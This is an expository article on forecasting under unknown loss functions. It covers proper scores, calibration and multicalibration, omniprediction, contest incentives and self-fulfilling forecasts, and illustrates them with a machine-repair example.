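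The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for probabilities as well as single-number forecasts, so researchers can compare the two for each forecaster. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) makes this comparison for economic growth and inflation. Most of the single numbers were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. An asymmetric loss function could explain this, but the comparison does not show what the forecasters were trying to minimise.

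Ordinary people may answer differently. In the New York Fed survey described earlier, the incomes people said they expected were consistent with modes but not with means or medians. Dimitriadis and colleagues based their test on the idea that nobody should be able to predict a good forecast's errors from information the forecaster had, including the forecast itself. The answers were consistent with medians when the test checked only whether they were too high or too low overall, but not when it also checked whether the errors varied with the size of the forecast. The evidence against means comes largely from people with low incomes. In the middle and upper thirds of the income range, the answers were consistent with both means and modes.

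A later analysis, *Consistent estimation of distribution functions under increasing concave and convex stochastic ordering* (2021), casts doubt on the result for medians. In 22% of cases, people earned exactly what they had predicted, and the test for medians does not handle such ties well. In simulations, it wrongly rejected true medians 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The paper concludes that the answers could be medians or modes, but not means. On average, people who predicted less than $25,000 earned more than they had predicted, and people who predicted more than $75,000 earned less. Adding up the answers to estimate total income is therefore likely to give the wrong total.

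### Does a full distribution solve the problem?

A forecaster who knows the true distribution can report it without knowing anyone's loss. Suppose the forecaster has information x, and let p_x be the true distribution of the outcome given x. A user with loss L then chooses the act

a* = arg min Σ p_x(y) L(a, y), where the minimum is over the acts a.

No other rule based on x has a lower expected loss, by the argument in the first section. The formula uses x only through p_x, so a user who sees only the distribution can choose as well as one who sees x itself. The argument holds for any L, so the same report works for every user. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes the distribution as the best "interface" between a decision-maker and the environment.

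The distribution also works for some users who do not minimise expected loss. Suppose the owner of the broken machine wants the smallest loss that can be guaranteed with 70% probability. Simeone proves that such a user can choose a set of outcomes with at least that probability and pick the act whose worst loss within the set is smallest. The repair takes 0, 1 or 2 days with probability 0.70, so waiting loses at most 2 units within this set. Hiring loses 3, so this owner should wait, although an owner who minimises expected loss should hire.

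The choice of set can change the owner's decision. If the forecaster had reported only the central 70% interval, which runs from 0 to 10 days, the worst loss from waiting would have been 10 units and the owner would have hired. The best set depends on the user's losses, so the forecaster can't always choose it for them, but an owner who has the four probabilities can choose it.

If a decision depends on several outcomes, a separate distribution for each may not be enough. Suppose two machines are under repair, each with a 0.30 probability of taking ten days. The probability that both take ten days could be anything from 0 to 0.30. An owner who can manage without one machine but not both needs that probability too.

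### When forecasts are imperfect

Real forecasters don't know the true distribution, so their ranking can depend on the choice of score. Patton shows that all proper scores rank two forecasters in the same order if one knows everything the other knows and more, both use models that can represent the truth, and neither model has errors in its estimated parameters. The better-informed forecaster then ranks first, because extra information never makes the best available decision worse. The same holds for forecasts of a mean or a quantile under all losses consistent for that feature. If any of the three conditions fails, the order can depend on the loss, even with unlimited data.

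In one of Patton's examples, two forecasters each correctly report the mean given what they know. The outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a shift of +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis that subtracts 5 with probability 0.05, and normal noise with variance 1. The first forecaster sees only the shift, and the second sees only whether there is a crisis. Under squared loss, their expected losses are 2.19 and 2.00, so the second is better. Under the Bregman loss with φ(t) = exp(t), they are 1.22 and 1.47, so the first is better. That loss gives more weight to decisions that depend on high values, and knowing whether there is a crisis helps little in predicting those values.

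Full distributions have the same problem. Patton simulated 10,000 days of stock returns with occasional large losses. One forecaster fitted a normal distribution to the past 100 days. The other used the past 100 returns themselves as the distribution, which is more flexible but less precise. Patton compared them using two versions of the CRPS, both strictly proper. The normal distribution scored better when all parts of the scale counted equally, but the past returns scored better when large losses counted most, because the normal distribution had the wrong shape there.

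Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared loss, the Federal Reserve's staff did better than the professional forecasters, who did slightly better than consumers. Other Bregman losses reversed these rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant under any of these losses.

Patton recommends announcing one specific loss so that forecasters can fit their models to it. Naming only the feature to forecast, such as the mean, still leaves infinitely many losses to choose from. Waghmare and Ziegel agree that the score should suit the application, and see no way to rank imperfect forecasts without choosing a score.

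Sometimes one forecast is better under all of these losses, and Ehm and colleagues show how to check. Every consistent loss for the mean is a weighted sum of regrets from simple decisions, such as whether to hire a replacement at price θ. A *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average regret against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, each forecaster is better at the prices where their curve is lower. The curves for the two repair-time forecasts compared earlier, 1 day and 6 days, cross at a price of 3.45 units.

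### What calibration guarantees

Forecasters can also aim for probabilities that people can safely take at face value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use an umbrella example to explain what calibration does for a decision-maker. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. If the true probability of rain is known, the best rule is to carry an umbrella when it is at least 0.1.

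The same rule is best with any calibrated forecast, if the forecast is all the person has to go on. It rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, so on those days leaving the umbrella at home has an average loss of 0.045 and carrying it has an average loss of 0.095. These match the expected losses calculated from the forecast, so the person can't do better by second-guessing it. The same argument works for every loss function.

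Calibration does not make a forecast informative. Suppose one forecaster always reports the long-run frequencies of the four repair times, while another checks whether the part is in stock before forecasting. Both are calibrated, but the owner's expected loss, calculated earlier, is 3 units with the first and 1.35 with the second.

Calibration can also fail for particular groups. Suppose half of all repairs go to a workshop where the chance of a ten-day repair is 0.10, and half to one where it is 0.50. A forecast of 0.30 for everyone is calibrated overall. If the shorter repairs keep their usual proportions, the average wait at the first workshop is 1.58 days, so its customers overpay by 1.42 units on average when they hire at 3. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each group on a chosen list, such as the customers of each workshop.

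Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much harm the errors do. Suppose it rains on 51% of the days with a forecast of 49%. This error affects only people whose threshold for taking a precaution is between 49% and 51%. If an unnecessary precaution has a loss of c and a missed event has a loss of 1 − c, as with the umbrella, the wrong choice adds at most 0.02 to their expected loss. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a measure by Hu and Wu based on this idea. Their *calibration decision loss* is the most any decision-maker would gain by using the true frequency behind each forecast instead of the forecast itself.

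*U-calibration*, which Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a less demanding standard. The error is small if every user who trusts the forecasts does about as well as they would have by sticking to the single act that looks best in hindsight, such as always hiring. Targets like these can be easier to reach than ordinary calibration. According to Gopalan and Hu, when forecasters must make T forecasts one after another against an unpredictable world, they can't keep the total calibration error to the order of √T in the worst case, but they can achieve roughly that rate on some newer measures.

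*Decision calibration* checks only the groups of cases that matter to the user. Ordinary calibration for the repair time would require a separate check for every combination of four probabilities, and most combinations might occur only once. An owner who either hires or waits can put the cases into two groups, one for each act, and check that the average forecast in each group matches the observed frequencies. If it does, the owner can trust the forecasts to give the right average loss for each act in each group. Someone with more options or a different hiring price would need a different check.

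Researchers are also looking for calibration measures that limit the harm to any decision-maker and can be estimated from a small sample, which is the aim of *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026).

### One predictor for many losses

A calibrated forecast may still be less useful than a simple rule of thumb. Omniprediction addresses this by comparing a predictor with a list of other rules. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) defines an omnipredictor as a predictor that is trained once and works for a family of losses. Each user treats its probabilities as true and chooses the best action for their own loss. The result must be at least as good, up to a small error, as the result of the best rule on the list for that loss.

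Researchers showed in 2022 that multicalibration is enough to achieve this. For any rule on the list, the cases can be grouped by the predictor's probability v and the act a that the rule recommends. If the predictor is calibrated within each group, the event happens in a share v of the group's cases. Under any loss, the best act for probability v then has an average loss in that group no higher than that of a, so a user who follows the predictor does at least as well as one who follows the rule. The calibration doesn't depend on the loss, so one predictor works for all losses.

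This broad guarantee may require hardly any more data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) finds that certain methods can cover all bounded proper losses with almost the same error rate as the best method for a single loss. The predictors can be complicated, though. One natural model scores each case with a weighted sum of its features and converts the score into a probability. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) notes that earlier efficient methods combine about 1/ε² such models to get within ε of the best rules, or 10,000 models for ε = 0.01. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) studies whether one forecaster can serve infinitely many losses when it must predict each case before seeing later ones.

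A much simpler method can improve existing forecasts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that *Pool Adjacent Violators*, an algorithm from 1955, is an omnipredictor when compared with all adjustments that don't reverse the forecasts' order. The algorithm sorts past cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups if the event was less frequent in the group with the higher forecast. Suppose three equally large groups had forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the event happened in 10%, 50% and 30% of them. The algorithm merges the last two groups and averages their frequencies, so the new forecasts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. It minimises squared loss, but the adjusted forecasts also suit other proper losses.

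An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to match the rules on its list, so if they are all poor, it may be poor too.

### When proper scores stop rewarding honesty

A proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want to minimise their expected loss and can't influence the outcome. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, they want to beat each other instead. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a repair has a 0.30 chance of taking ten days. The one with the smaller squared error wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If both are honest, each wins with probability 0.50. If one reports 0.29 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the repair is short, which has probability 0.70. The other can respond by going lower, and so on until both report 0. Neither then gains by changing, because a higher report would win only 30% of the time. The organiser learns only that both forecasters think a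 short repair is more likely.

With more questions, skill has more influence on who wins, but a forecaster who is behind can still improve their chances by taking risks. Organisers can remove this incentive by paying every forecaster according to their own score. If there can be only one prize, they can award it by lottery, for example by giving each of two forecasters a chance of winning equal to ½ plus half of the rival's squared error minus half of their own. A forecaster then maximises their chance of winning by minimising their own expected error, so they again do best by reporting honestly.

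The second problem arises when a forecast changes the outcome. The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the probabilities stay the same whatever the forecaster reports. Suppose a bank has a 0.10 chance of failing, but any published forecast above 0.50 would cause a run that made failure certain. A forecast of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has an error of zero, because publishing it makes the bank fail. Each forecast equals the probability of failure once it is published, but the forecaster gets a better score for the one that causes the failure.

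In other cases, no forecast can be right. Suppose a workshop manager orders a spare part in advance whenever the forecast chance of a ten-day repair is above 0.20, and ordering it lowers the chance from 0.30 to 0.05. Any forecast above 0.20 is then too high, and any forecast of 0.20 or less is too low. The forecaster gets the best score by reporting just over 0.20, even though the true chance is then 0.05.

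The manager could instead ask for two forecasts, one if the workshop orders the part and one if it does not. The honest answers are 0.05 and 0.30, and both are useful for deciding whether to order. But only the forecast for the option the manager chooses can be scored. A forecaster who influences the decision may also steer the manager towards ordering because the result would then be easier to predict. A fixed fee would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the reward for accuracy.

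### What to report when the reader's loss is unknown

If a quantity has only a few possible values, the forecaster should list them with their probabilities. For a continuous quantity, a list of quantiles is often more practical, but it doesn't show how far the distribution extends beyond the last one. Suppose 0.03 of the probability in the repair example moves from 10 days to 100. The 0.95 quantile is still 10 days, but the mean rises from 3.45 to 6.15. An owner who could hire a replacement for 5 units should now do so, but could not tell this from quantiles that stop at 0.95. The report should also give the mean or describe the tail in more detail. If readers' decisions depend on several quantities together, the forecaster can supply a set of complete scenarios, as weather services do with ensembles.

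Many readers also want a single number, and the forecaster should say whether it is the mean, median or mode. A reader planning a yearly budget for many repairs needs the mean, while one betting on the exact number of days a repair will take needs the mode. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention that the Bank of England's Inflation Report gave the mean, median and mode of its forecasts separately.

Readers also need evidence that the probabilities are reliable. The forecaster can show how often events happened at each stated probability, overall and for important groups. Since a forecaster who always reports the long-run frequencies can be perfectly calibrated, the report should also compare the forecasts with those frequencies under a named proper score. It should also state which actions the forecast assumes. For example, a manager deciding whether to order a part in advance needs to know whether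 "a 30% chance of a ten-day repair" assumes that nobody orders it.
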